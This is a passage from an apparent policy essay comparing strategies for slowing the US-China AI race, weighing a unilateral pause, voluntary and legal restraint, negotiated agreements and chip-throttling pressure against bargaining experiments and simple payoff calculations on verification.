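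Advisers disagree about what to do first. Lifland recommends a unilateral pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", followed by a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems set on racing to superintelligence, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Lifland argues that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown alone would not be enough.

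A complete pause would be a far more informative signal than a six-week delay, since a country determined to win would hardly risk it. But the United States would also lose much more if China did not respond. Osgood recommended small steps to limit this kind of loss. The experiments on step size suggest a step in between, large enough that a hostile side would be reluctant to fake it but small enough that a trustworthy side would dare to take it. Lifland's plan includes a fallback, which limits the loss if American officials recognize a refusal quickly, but that would be difficult when they cannot see what Chinese developers are training.

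Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He prefers voluntary steps by companies, then laws that bind all American developers, alongside coordination with China. Such laws would stop domestic rivals from profiting from one company's restraint. They would also send a clearer signal, because it would come from a government, which could not abandon it as easily as a company can change its plans.

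In their letter, the employees put more weight on agreement, and ask first for the technical and political means to make one work. John Schulman, who signed it, wanted companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, even before the government became involved. Negotiated pacing lets each side see what the other will offer before it gives anything up. This arrangement made groups more efficient in the pledge-and-review experiment. Altman's offer to slow down alongside other developers could lead to such an agreement, but a conditional offer alone leaves each company waiting for another to start.

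In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) would start with pressure. They argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to seek a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China's progress, for example by cutting its access to chips.

The case for pressure is strongest if China prefers a race to mutual restraint. With deadlock payoffs (40 for racing alone, 20 if both race, 0 for mutual restraint and −20 for restraining itself alone), no concession will persuade it to stop. But if throttling would reduce its payoff by more than 20 units, a deal that removes that threat becomes better for China than continuing to race.

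It is easier to get China to sign an agreement than to comply with it. Once the United States has slowed down, China could gain 40 units by racing in secret. If throttling takes away 50 units when China is caught, the United States has to detect cheating at least 80 per cent of the time to remove the incentive. Pressure therefore needs good verification as much as restraint does.

Threats can also create the hostility that the threatening side assumed. In Deutsch's experiments, open threats drew less cooperation than self-defence without threats. If China's real worry is that the United States wants to hold it back, throttling will confirm that worry. Leng's studies of crises support pressure more, since states did better when they showed resolve before offering cooperation. But the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips for several years, so Chinese officials have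 already seen its resolve and have much less evidence that it would accept equal restraint.
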